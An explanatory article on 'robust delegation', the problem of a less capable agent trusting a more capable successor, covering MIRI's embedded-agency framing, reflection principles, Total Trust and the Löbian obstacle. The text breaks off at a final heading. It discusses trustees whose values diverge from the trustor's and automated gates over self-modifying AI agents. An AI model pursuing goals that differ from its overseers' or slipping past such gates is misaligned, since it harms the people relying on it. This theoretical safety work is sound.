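# Robust delegation: trusting a more capable successor as one problem

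## The problem of relying on an agent more capable than oneself

Robust delegation is the problem of making a more capable agent reliably serve the goals of the less capable agent that created it or depends on it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The problem belongs to both the theory of rational agency and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

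The name "robust delegation" comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. Garrabrant sketched the questions in an October 2017 post, *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, at first under the label "subagent alignment". MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, a chapter of an online series, presented them more fully in November 2018. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) turned the series into a single article.

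They state the problem roughly as follows. An agent cannot reach its goals as it is, so it makes a successor to help and decides exactly what that successor is like. The successor is worth making only if it is more capable than its maker. What would ensure that it keeps pursuing the maker's goals? Here, the trustor is the agent that relies on another, and the trustee is the agent it relies on.

Economists have long studied the principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another while having its own interests and information, as managers do for shareholders. Demski and Garrabrant class robust delegation as a special type of this problem, with an unusual division of power. Shareholders hire managers who already exist, whereas the trustor designs the trustee. In one sense this gives the trustor all the power, but in another the trustee has all the power because it is much more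 intelligent.

### Three cases

The problem takes three forms in the 2018 text. In the most familiar, a human builds an AI system that must be trustworthy enough to help with the human's goals. Researchers usually call this the AI alignment problem.

An agent may also have to rely on its own future self. Someone visiting a new city plans the driving route but not every step, because their later self will be there and can work out the rest. This takes more trust the longer the agent keeps learning, because after enough years the later self may be far more capable than the one that made the plan. Demski and Garrabrant took this case from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 work on "tiling" agents. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it in itself or its successors.

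On their account, an AI system is in an even harder position when it has to build a successor more intelligent than itself and keep that successor trustworthy and helpful. This was largely hypothetical in 2018 but no longer is. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe AI agents that propose changes to their own code and prompts while an automated gate accepts or rejects each one. The paper proves that, in full generality, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A single plan can also depend on both human trust in an AI and that AI's trust in its successor. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses a strategy in which people would hand AIs virtually all the work of developing more capable, aligned successors. Anyone who adopted it would be relying on systems that the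 trusted AIs had yet to build.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession. A monarch can choose and educate an heir, but has no further say once the heir reigns. Founders of organisations face something similar when they try to set up an institution that will keep to its purpose. Royal succession illustrates the loss of control better than the gap in ability, since an heir is usually about as clever as the parent. Monarchs have also never been able to specify an heir's mind.

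### Two sources of difficulty

Demski and Garrabrant, who hold that no deep difference separates the cases, trace the difficulty to two facts about the trustor.

One problem is that the trustor may not fully understand itself or its own goals. If it cannot specify exactly what it wants, it can hardly guarantee that the trustee will deliver it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, an earlier MIRI research agenda, observe that people express their goals in high-level notions such as "flourishing humans". They then show that even a much simpler goal, maximizing the amount of diamond in the world, is hard to specify. Diamond has a precise definition in terms of its atomic structure, but the system's model of the world might be a computer program that generates the history of its environment, and nothing in that program may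 be labelled as an atom. Somebody still has to say which patterns in the model count as diamond. If the trustor settles for a rough statement of its goal instead, it faces Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal once something optimizes it.

Delegation has no point unless the trustee may do things the trustor cannot foresee, because the trustor wants help from something that will learn what the trustor does not know and use skills the trustor lacks. The trustor therefore cannot, even in principle, check every action beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a parent agent could work out what its successor would do in every scenario, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of chess, where anyone who could predict each move of a superhuman program could play at least as well as the program by making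 the predicted moves.

Some delegation avoids this problem. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a "smart" military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing program verification methods to ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general's behaviour would be a different kind of problem, because it has far more autonomy and more ways to affect the future, and it is valuable partly because it can find strategies that nobody on its own side expected.

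Each difficulty rules out the obvious solution to the other. If the trustor could state its goals exactly, it could use them to judge actions it had not foreseen. If it could foresee every action, it could veto the bad ones without having written down what made them bad. Since it can do neither, it has to approve a general way of acting, by a standard it can state only in part. This is also why Demski and Garrabrant resist picturing the successor as a treacherous servant. They grant that it might be malicious, but they think nobody yet knows what it would mean for it not to be.

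In their view, an excellent formal account should cover arbitrarily capable successors "without throwing up any errors", including an agent that keeps learning until it is much smarter than its past self. A method that works only while the gap in ability is small would be useful, but it would not be a theory of robust delegation in their sense.

### The trustee's side

Even a trustee that only wants to help has to decide what to do in situations the trustor cannot understand, while serving the trustor's goals, which it can see are inconsistent.

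Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this problem with a toddler. They start from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016, in which an AI system tries to choose helpful actions while working out what a human wants. They then replace the AI with an adult and the human with a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational for the adult to see it as pursuing anything in particular, or it may pursue something in terms that make no sense to the adult, as when a child wants to bring the moon home. The adult can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by putting questions in the right way, so even an honest helper who asks "is this what you want?" gets an answer that depends partly on how the helper asked.

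The toddler cannot solve this problem by supervising the helper. To be of much use, a helper has to be in some sense more capable than the toddler, which also makes the toddler a poor judge of its work. The helper could try to learn the toddler's goals by watching what the toddler does instead of asking, but this has a limit too. Demski and Garrabrant cite Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which shows that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover an irrational agent's goals.

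### The standard theory of belief and choice

Formal work on the problem starts from the ordinary theory of rational belief and choice, which has few parts. Much of this work concerns cases where the theory no longer applies.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Somebody who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes one common interpretation, which ties credence to betting. For someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain, a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains is 80 dollars.

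The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ measures how much the agent prefers outcome $o$, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent does $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an expected utility of 4, so the theory recommends carrying the umbrella.

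*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) treats delegation as a choice of this kind. In one of its examples, the world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the trustor has a credence of 0.5 in each. One option is worth 1 in *a* and −1 in *b*, and the other is worth −1 in *a* and 1 in *b*. If the trustor chooses for herself, she expects 0 from either option. The trustee is better informed, with a credence of 0.8 in *a* when the state is *a* and 0.9 in *b* when the state is *b*. It therefore picks the better option in both states, so the trustor expects 1 from delegating.

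The calculation is this simple because the trustor in the example knows how the trustee's credences line up with the truth and that it cares about the same payoffs, both of which are normally in doubt. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may differ, being willing to hand over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Handing over a particular kind of decision can still be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment, much as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The proofs assume that both parties maximize expected utility and reason as good Bayesians, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely true in practice.

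Bayesian updating is the rule for changing credences when evidence arrives. Take a detective with three suspects and credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in their guilt. A firm alibi clears the first. The detective drops that credence to zero and scales up the others in proportion, to 0.6 and 0.4. Where the evidence only makes a hypothesis $h$ more or less likely, Bayes' theorem gives the new credence after evidence $e$:

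$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

A prior is the set of credences held before the evidence came in. Updating requires one, and the prior matters a great deal. After seeing a hundred black ravens in a row, one person will become more confident that the next raven is black, while another, with a different but equally consistent prior, will become less confident.

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, with a credence above zero. The assumption fails if the detective's culprit is a fourth person whom nobody thought of, since scaling up a credence of zero leaves it at zero. Demski and Garrabrant recall a guarantee that holds even then: a hypothesis that began with a credence of 1/8 can never beat the Bayesian reasoner by more than a factor of eight in the total probability each assigns to the observations. But this guarantee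 covers only predictions. The detective's credences may still swing between two innocent people forever, and estimates of anything hidden, such as a motive, may be badly wrong.

Another assumption, logical omniscience, is that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine. Somebody drops a ball into the box, and it will leave by one of two chutes. In the standard theory, a reasoner who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows which chute the ball will leave by, but a real reasoner with the same knowledge may have no idea. Real reasoners can also learn by calculation alone. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he worked out that it implied an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this episode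 as a standing difficulty for the updating rule, since he had no new evidence to update on.

The assumption of logical omniscience is a particular problem for delegation. An agent should be able to believe that its future self will act rationally without knowing what it will do. But a logically omniscient agent that believes this already knows which policy is best, so it can predict what its future self will do. The theory therefore excludes the only trustees worth having, those whose actions the trustor cannot foresee.

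These assumptions rest on a picture that Demski and Garrabrant call dualistic, in which the agent is separate from its environment and acts on it from outside. Their example is Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, takes this picture to its limit. It weighs every computable environment it might be in, but it is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of them.

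Emmy, unlike Alexei, is an embedded agent. She lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of parts that she or anything else in the world can alter. Demski and Garrabrant derive the need for delegation from these last two facts. Because the world is large, Emmy may not be able to achieve her goals as she is, and because she is made of parts, she can become or build something more capable. Bayesian updating would normally explain how she remains one coherent agent while she learns, but it requires her to start out large enough to model the many ways the world might be. She is too small for that, so she needs another reason to trust her future beliefs.

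## Trusting one's own future beliefs: the reflection principle from 1984

Philosophers had asked how far a person should trust their own later beliefs long before anyone put the question about AI successors. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person treats their future self as an expert, much as most people treat a good weather forecaster. He called the principle Reflection. Let $P$ be someone's credences today, $A$ any proposition and $r$ a number between 0 and 1. Then

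$$P(A \mid \text{my future credence in } A \text{ is } r) = r$$

If I learn that tomorrow I will be 80% confident of rain, I should be 80% confident now. Usually I don't know what I will think tomorrow, so my credence today should be the average of the credences I might have then, weighted by how likely I am to have each. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives an example. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in $F$, and expects that her credence in another event, $E$, would be 0.6 if she learned that $F$ is true and 0.2 if she learned that it is false. The reflection principle requires her credence in $E$ today to be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. She may be sure that her credence will change, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

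An agent who is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence automatically obeys Reflection. Van Fraassen defended the principle as a requirement even on agents who lack that certainty.

### The betting argument

Suppose an agent's credence in $A$ is 0.5 today and she is sure that it will be 0.8 tomorrow. A ticket pays one dollar if $A$ is true. Today she thinks 50 cents is a fair price, so a bookie buys a ticket from her for 50 cents. Tomorrow she will think 80 cents is fair, so he sells it back to her for 80 cents. The two trades cancel out, and she has lost 30 cents whether or not $A$ is true. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if each bet is acceptable to the agent but together they are certain to lose her money. If the bets are made at different times, it is a diachronic Dutch book.

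The argument also works when the agent is unsure what she will think (Briggs 2009, *Distorted Reflection*). Say she gives a probability of 0.25 to having a credence of 0.8 tomorrow, and her credence in $A$, supposing that this happens, is still 0.5. The bookie, who needs to know nothing she doesn't, makes two bets today. He buys the ticket from her for 50 cents, but the sale is void unless her credence reaches 0.8. He also makes a side bet that she considers fair: she pays him 7.5 cents if her credence does not reach 0.8, and he pays her 22.5 cents if it does. If it does not, he keeps the 7.5 cents. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents, making 30 cents, and pays out 22.5, so he is again 7.5 cents ahead.

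Almost the same Dutch book argument supports Bayesian updating, so problems for Reflection also worried people who cared little about Reflection. If a bookie's guaranteed profit doesn't prove that violating Reflection is irrational, it is unclear why it should prove that failing to update by Bayes' rule is irrational.

### Futures that deserve no trust

Ulysses knew that when his ship passed the sirens, he would be convinced he should steer towards them. Adopting that conviction in advance would have been absurd, and he had his crew tie him to the mast instead. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of his critics' examples resembled this story.

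Briggs collects six types of counterexample to reflection. In David Christensen's, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not conclude that they can probably fly. In William Talbott's, a person eating spaghetti knows they will forget the meal and later remember only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection implies that they should now be only 10% confident that they are eating spaghetti. Patrick Maher imagines a magician, Persi, who probably knows how a coin landed but could make anyone certain of either result.

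Christensen concluded that diachronic Dutch books reveal no irrationality. He compared an agent whose beliefs today conflict with her beliefs tomorrow to two people who disagree, neither of whom need be at fault. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. This objection has some force for delegation, since an agent that regarded its later self as a stranger could not make the traveller's plan from the previous section, which leaves the details to that later self.

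Briggs keeps Reflection and adds an escape clause. The agent must obey it if she is certain that she will update in the Bayesian way and that the evidence she updates on will be true. Given some idealizing assumptions, such as that she knows her own present credences, this qualified principle follows from the laws of probability. For everyone else there is a correction term:

$$P(A \mid \text{my future credence in } A \text{ is } r) = r - D_r$$

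Here $D_r$ is the amount by which the agent expects $r$ to exceed what her future evidence will support. Suppose she is 90% sure that Persi knows how the coin landed, and she knows that if he reports heads she will become certain of heads. Given that report, there is a 90% chance that he knows the result and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly, so the evidence supports a credence of 0.95. $D_r$ is therefore 0.05, and she should now be 95% confident of heads, supposing that she will become certain of it. In the drug case, $D_r$ equals the whole difference between $r$ and her current credence that she can fly, so that credence does not change.

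The correction follows from the probability axioms, so it cannot be wrong. It is useful only if the agent can estimate $D_r$, which requires knowing how her later judgement is likely to err. People know a fair amount about how drugs and forgetting affect judgement, but a trustor knows much less about the characteristic errors of a mind more capable than its own.

Briggs explains the guaranteed loss by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both $A$ and not-$A$ is incoherent, since their beliefs cannot all be true. Someone who believes that they hold two such beliefs only doubts themselves, and may be right to. Ulysses would lose money to van Fraassen's bookie, but the bookie would profit from Ulysses' accurate prediction that he will lose his judgement. On this account, the Dutch book for Bayesian updating reveals incoherence, while the one for Reflection reveals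 only self-doubt.

Other papers reach the same conclusion about Reflection by different arguments. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani counts an agent as incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved, just as a logical contradiction is false however one reads its terms. The bets used against an agent who violates the probability axioms meet this standard, but those used against an agent who violates Reflection do not. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) objects to the infallibility assumptions behind van Fraassen's argument. It proves that without them, an agent who violates Reflection but updates in the Bayesian way faces no sure loss, though an agent who updates in some other way still does.

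### Lost information

Forgetting differs from being drugged, because the future self may reason perfectly well from what it still remembers. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that one should then go on deferring to its judgement and make up for the missing information. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that I have been secretly seeding the clouds. I should not adopt her 5%, and I should not ignore her either. I should believe what she would believe if she knew about the clouds. Elga calls an adviser one treats in this way a guru, as opposed to an expert, whose opinion one simply adopts:

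$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser's credences are } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

$X$ is whatever I know that the adviser does not. Joe remembers having sushi this morning and expects to have forgotten it in a year. His future self will doubt that he had sushi, but would be confident given Joe's present memories, so Joe can stay confident now. Under some earlier proposals, Reflection did not apply to such cases, but Elga's version does. It needs one more repair for people who lose track of time. Suppose someone without a watch is waiting for a train that will come in exactly one hour or not at all. They will grow doubtful after fifty-five minutes, but that is no reason to be doubtful at the start.

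In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) treats van Fraassen's original principle as one about learning and other favourable changes of opinion, and supplements it with a new principle.

Elga thinks few people deserve complete deference. For example, if my forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, I would conclude that she had gone mad. This complicates delegation, because a trustee more capable than the trustor will sometimes reach true conclusions that look just as strange.

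### Experts who doubt themselves

A good adviser is often unsure whether they deserve to be relied on. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that nobody can obey Reflection towards such an adviser.

Their example has two possible situations, *a* and *b*. The expert's credence that the situation is *a* is 0.7 in *a* and 0.4 in *b*. If the trustor learns that the expert's credence in *a* is 0.7, the trustor can be certain of *a*, because the expert has that credence only in *a*. But reflection requires the trustor's credence in *a* to be 0.7. The expert does not make the same inference because "the expert" stands for a description, such as "whoever is best informed" or "what the evidence supports", and the person who fits it may not know that they do. Dorst and colleagues call an expert of this kind modest.

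The most popular repair is New Reflection, which resembles Elga's treatment of the forecaster. The trustor adopts the credences the expert would have after learning what its own credences were. In the example, both parties would then be certain of *a*, and the contradiction disappears.

But New Reflection permits deference to an adviser who is reliably wrong. Suppose there are two possible situations, *a* and *b*, and the trustor has credence 0.5 in each. In *a* the expert's credence in *a* is 0.2, and in *b* the expert's credence in *b* is 0.2. If the trustor and the expert both learned the expert's credences, both would know which situation they were in, so they would agree and New Reflection holds. Now suppose the trustor lets the expert choose between a bet on *a* and a bet on *b*, each worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The expert always picks the losing bet, so the trustor gets −1 for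 certain by delegating, compared with an expected value of 0 from choosing alone.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues take this preference about who decides as the mark of deference. On their proposal, which they call Value, someone defers to an expert if, whatever decision they faced, they would expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's credences settle it as by using their own. They then ask how the two parties' opinions must be related for this to hold. The answer is a principle called Total Trust. For every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

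$$E_\pi[X \mid E(X) \geq t] \geq t$$

$E_\pi$ is the trustor's estimate and $E(X)$ is the expert's, whatever it may be. If the trustor learns only that the expert's estimate of tomorrow's rainfall is at least ten millimetres, the trustor's own estimate must also be at least ten millimetres. Applying this to $-X$ gives the corresponding rule for low estimates.

Modest experts can satisfy the inequality. Suppose the expert has credence 0.9 in *a* when *a* is true and 0.8 in *b* when *b* is true, and the trustor starts with credence 0.5 in each. On learning that the expert's credence in *a* is at least 0.9, the trustor raises its own to 1, which satisfies the inequality although Reflection fails. The reliably wrong expert does not satisfy it, because learning that this expert is at least 80% confident of *a* would lower the trustor's credence in *a* to 0.

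Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. The proof that Value implies Total Trust is short. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that for some $X$ and $t$ the trustor expects less than $t$ from $X$ given that the expert's estimate is at least $t$. Offer a choice between $X$ and a fixed payment slightly below $t$. The expert will take $X$ exactly when its estimate is at least $t$, and in those cases the trustor expects less from $X$ than from the payment. The trustor would therefore rather take the payment than delegate, so Value fails too.

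For the other direction, suppose the trustor thinks some option would do better than whatever the expert ends up choosing. Consider how much this option would gain over the expert's choice. If Total Trust held, there would have to be some situation in which the expert also expected such a gain from an option. Take the situation and option where the expert's expected gain is largest. Whenever the expert estimates the gain to be that large, it chooses that option, so the actual gain is zero, which contradicts Total Trust.

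The principle has to cover every quantity, because a version limited to credences in propositions is too weak. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer search. It has three possible situations, in which the trustor has credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third, so the trustor expects to lose 0.26 on it. The expert would always accept the bet, because it is worth at least 0.3 on any credences the expert might have. Yet the trustor satisfies the weaker principle towards this expert for every proposition.

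Someone totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if they expect it to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable, roughly, if reporting one's honest estimate always gets the best expected score. Expecting the expert to do better on one popular measure, the average squared error of its credences, does not guarantee even the weaker principle about propositions.

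Dorst and colleagues summarize the result as "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". This result is attractive for delegation because it puts the question in terms of outcomes. A trustor can be better off handing over the choice without being able to reproduce the trustee's opinions, or even thinking them well calibrated.

### An overconfident adviser worth trusting

Trust in an expert can be limited to certain questions. Most people would let a weather forecaster decide whether they should carry an umbrella, but not whether they should eat an old banana. Dorst and colleagues define local versions of their principles, which apply only to quantities that the answer to a given question settles. Total Trust and Reflection coincide when an expert has no self-doubt and one defers to them about everything, but they differ when one defers only about some question, even if the expert has no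 self-doubt.

Take a forecaster, Alice, who always gives one of four credences in rain. The trustor's beliefs about her match this record of 120 days:

| Alice's credence in rain | Days | Days with rain | Trustor's credence on hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 21 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

It rains on 48 of the 120 days, so the trustor's credence in rain is 0.4 before hearing from Alice. Alice is overconfident. It rains on only 70% of the days when she is at 75%, so the trustor who hears "75%" should settle on 70%, and Reflection fails. Total Trust about rain still holds. It rains on 27 of the 36 days when Alice is at least 75% confident, exactly 75%, and on 21 of the 84 days when she is at most 25% confident, exactly 25%.

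Suppose a bet wins 28 dollars if it rains and loses 72 if it does not, so it is worth taking only at a credence above 0.72. Deciding alone, the trustor refuses it and gets nothing. Alice accepts it on the 36 days when her credence is at least 75%, wins 27 times, loses 9 times, and gains 108 dollars, or 90 cents a day. The trustor would call it a mistake to accept on the 75% days, which together lose 60 dollars, but Alice's six days of certainty bring in 168. With other stakes the amounts change, but the trustor never expects to do worse by letting Alice decide about a bet on rain.

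The trustor would do better still by hearing Alice's forecast and then deciding alone, taking the bet only on the days when Alice is certain and making 1.40 dollars a day. So the trustor can have something to add even when the trustee is superior on the whole question. *Deference to AI* (2025) defends a related "total evidence" account, on which an AI's output should be weighed with everything else one knows, against the view that it should simply replace one's own judgement. The trustor cannot hear the forecast and then decide if they cannot be there for the decision, which is the usual reason for delegating.

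### Agents who do not know their own credences

The betting argument changes again once an agent may be ignorant of her own beliefs. Zollman and Dorst describe an agent with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it does, she will learn this and become certain. If it lands tails, she will fail to update from 0.5. Her expected credence in heads tomorrow is therefore 0.75, which violates Reflection.

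If she is still at 0.5 tomorrow, she may fail to infer that the coin landed tails because she doesn't know what her credence is. Zollman and Dorst call this agent non-introspective. Or she may know her credence but have lost today's certainty that heads would have convinced her. They call this agent unstable.

They test both agents in three versions of the betting argument. In the first, the agent posts her prices and the bookie responds. He buys a one-dollar ticket on heads from her today for 50 cents. If tomorrow's price is a dollar, he does nothing and collects on the ticket. If it is 50 cents, the coin must have landed tails, and he sells her two tickets on heads for 50 cents each. Either way she loses 50 cents. In the second version, the bookie offers bets and watches which ones she accepts. In the third, he must fix in advance every bet he will offer on each day.

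The unstable agent loses in all three versions, and Zollman and Dorst judge her incoherent. In the first two, the non-introspective agent can infer from the price she is about to post that the coin landed tails and correct herself, in which case her violation of Reflection disappears as soon as she acts. Otherwise, the bookie wins. In the third version she is safe, because she still expects her future credences to serve her at least as well as her present ones in any decision, and Dorst and colleagues had shown that this rules out any such fixed set of bets.

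Zollman and Dorst think the disagreement depends on whether the agent is known to act reliably on her credences. If she is, she can infer what she believes from her own behaviour, and she soon satisfies Reflection again. If the link between belief and action is noisy, violations can last and may even be rational. They leave open which notion of coherence suits such an agent.

She could restore Reflection by ignoring the coin and staying at 0.5 even when it lands heads. But she would then know less after heads and no more after tails, and she expects to do at least as well with the lopsided habit in any decision. I think this is a good reason to prefer Total Trust to Reflection as a standard for successors, since nobody would want to make a successor more ignorant just to satisfy Reflection.

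### Whose payoffs

All of these results assume that the trustee chooses by the trustor's values. In the definition of Value, the expert supplies the credences and the trustor supplies the payoffs. Suppose Alice decides each day whether the trustor takes an even one-dollar bet on rain. If she wants what the trustor wants, she accepts on 36 of the 120 days, wins 27 times and loses 9 times, and the trustor gains an average of 15 cents a day over the 120 days. Now suppose that Alice earns a commission on every bet she accepts and cares only about the commission. She accepts on all 120 days, and the trustor loses an average of 20 cents a day. Her forecasts are as good as before and the trustor still totally trusts them, but delegating to her is now a mistake. Herrmann and colleagues address this gap by letting the two parties' values differ.

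The principle also assumes that the trustor has an opinion about how the expert's credences relate to the truth. In Alice's case, the trustor had 120 days of forecasts to learn from, but a successor that does not exist yet has no record. Elga sets aside the question of how far to trust a given adviser as too large and too dependent on the subject. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025) returns to Alvin Goldman's 2001 version of that question, how novices can trust putative experts.

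Finally, these theorems assume realizability and logical omniscience, and an embedded agent can count on neither. MIRI's researchers first tried to get self-trust from formal proof. Researchers later sought it without logical omniscience through logical induction, a method for assigning credences to unproved mathematical statements.

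## Self-trust by proof: Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle, 2013 to 2015

When IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, this was enough for them to conclude that the program was trying to win and reasoned effectively toward that goal.

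Vinge's principle, named after the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent designing another agent usually has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the other agent will do. Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to trust an agent under this restriction, and it applies to an agent's own thinking too. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute cannot know what thoughts will come, but would not bother if those thoughts seemed likely to be aimed at losing.

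Standard decision theory ignores the principle because it assumes a logically omniscient agent, which could predict what its later self will do. In their 2015 survey of the subject, summarized in MIRI's *New report*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares therefore recommended studying agents that rely on formal proof. A proof can show that a program will never take a certain action, even if no one can predict what the program will do. They thought real-world agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

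### An agent that acts only on proof

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an agent with a goal *G* that the world either meets or fails to meet, such as "the dam holds". The agent reasons in a proof system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic and whatever the agent knows about the world. It performs an action only after finding a proof in *T* that the action achieves *G*.

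One of its possible actions is to build a successor. Suppose the successor would follow the same rule and use the same *T*. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove the following:

*For every action b, if the successor does b, then T proves that b achieves G.*

This respects Vinge's principle, because the statement covers all the successor's possible actions at once and predicts none of them. But the agent may build the successor only if it can prove that doing so achieves *G*, and for that it needs a slightly different statement:

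*For every action b, if the successor does b, then b achieves G.*

To get from the first to the second, the agent must infer from "*T* proves that *b* achieves *G*" that *b* really does achieve *G*. Anyone who accepts the axioms of *T* makes this inference without hesitation. The agent has to make it inside *T*. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "*T* proves $\varphi$", and let $\varphi$ be the statement that *b* achieves *G*. The agent then needs *T* to prove

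$$\Box\varphi \to \varphi$$

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system like *T* can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$ itself. The argument uses three facts about provability:

- If *T* proves a sentence, then *T* also proves that it proves the sentence.
- *T* can itself prove this first fact, so it proves $\Box X \to \Box\Box X$ for every sentence *X*.
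- If *T* proves that *X* implies *Y*, and proves *X*, then it proves *Y*. *T* can prove this fact too.

Now suppose that *T* proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. By a technique due to Gödel, one can write a sentence *L* that *T* proves to be equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then $\varphi$", or $\Box L \to \varphi$. Reasoning inside *T*:

1. Assume that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves the equivalent sentence, $\Box L \to \varphi$.
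2. *T* also proves that it proves *L*, which is $\Box L$.
3. From these two, *T* proves $\varphi$. So $\Box L$ implies $\Box\varphi$.
4. By supposition $\Box\varphi$ implies $\varphi$, so $\Box L$ implies $\varphi$.
5. But "$\Box L$ implies $\varphi$" is equivalent to *L*. So *T* has proved *L*, and therefore proves $\Box L$.
6. From steps 4 and 5, $\varphi$ follows.

This holds whether or not $\varphi$ is true. If *T* could prove that its own proofs about the dam are reliable, then for every action *b* open to the successor, including opening all the floodgates, it would also prove that *b* achieves *G*. The agent could then approve its successor, but it could just as easily approve one that acted at random, so the approval would be worthless.

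Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If $\varphi$ is the sentence 0 = 1, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent, which a consistent *T* cannot prove. So if *T* is consistent, the agent cannot in general approve a successor that uses *T*, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Even continuing unchanged requires approval, because it leaves the next step to an agent with the same code.

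The mathematician Nik Weaver gives a more everyday version in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013). A machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence the machine needs before it may act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but the report tells it only that the sentence is provable. It still has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

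### How far the obstacle extends

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but this does not remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch proved in 2019. Let $\varphi[k]$ be a claim about a program that can search for proofs up to length *k*. If the system proves, for all large *k*, that a proof of $\varphi[k]$ no longer than *k* would make $\varphi[k]$ true, then it proves $\varphi[k]$ for every large enough *k*. The paper also applies the theorem usefully to a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists if the length limit is high enough.

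Replacing proof with knowledge or belief does not help either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most formal models of agents use, assume the same three facts about what an agent knows or believes. Adding self-referential sentences makes these logics inconsistent.

The obstacle also affects the best-known earlier design for a self-improving program, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues describe it as a system that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) identifies two difficulties with it. The machine cannot prove that a new version using the same theory is consistent, and it cannot prove that a rewrite is better than making no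 change. The second difficulty arises because the machine cannot prove that its present theory is free of contradiction. A machine with a contradictory theory can "prove" any action acceptable, including the best one possible, so the machine cannot rule out that it would happen to choose the best action without the rewrite.

### Ways round the obstacle

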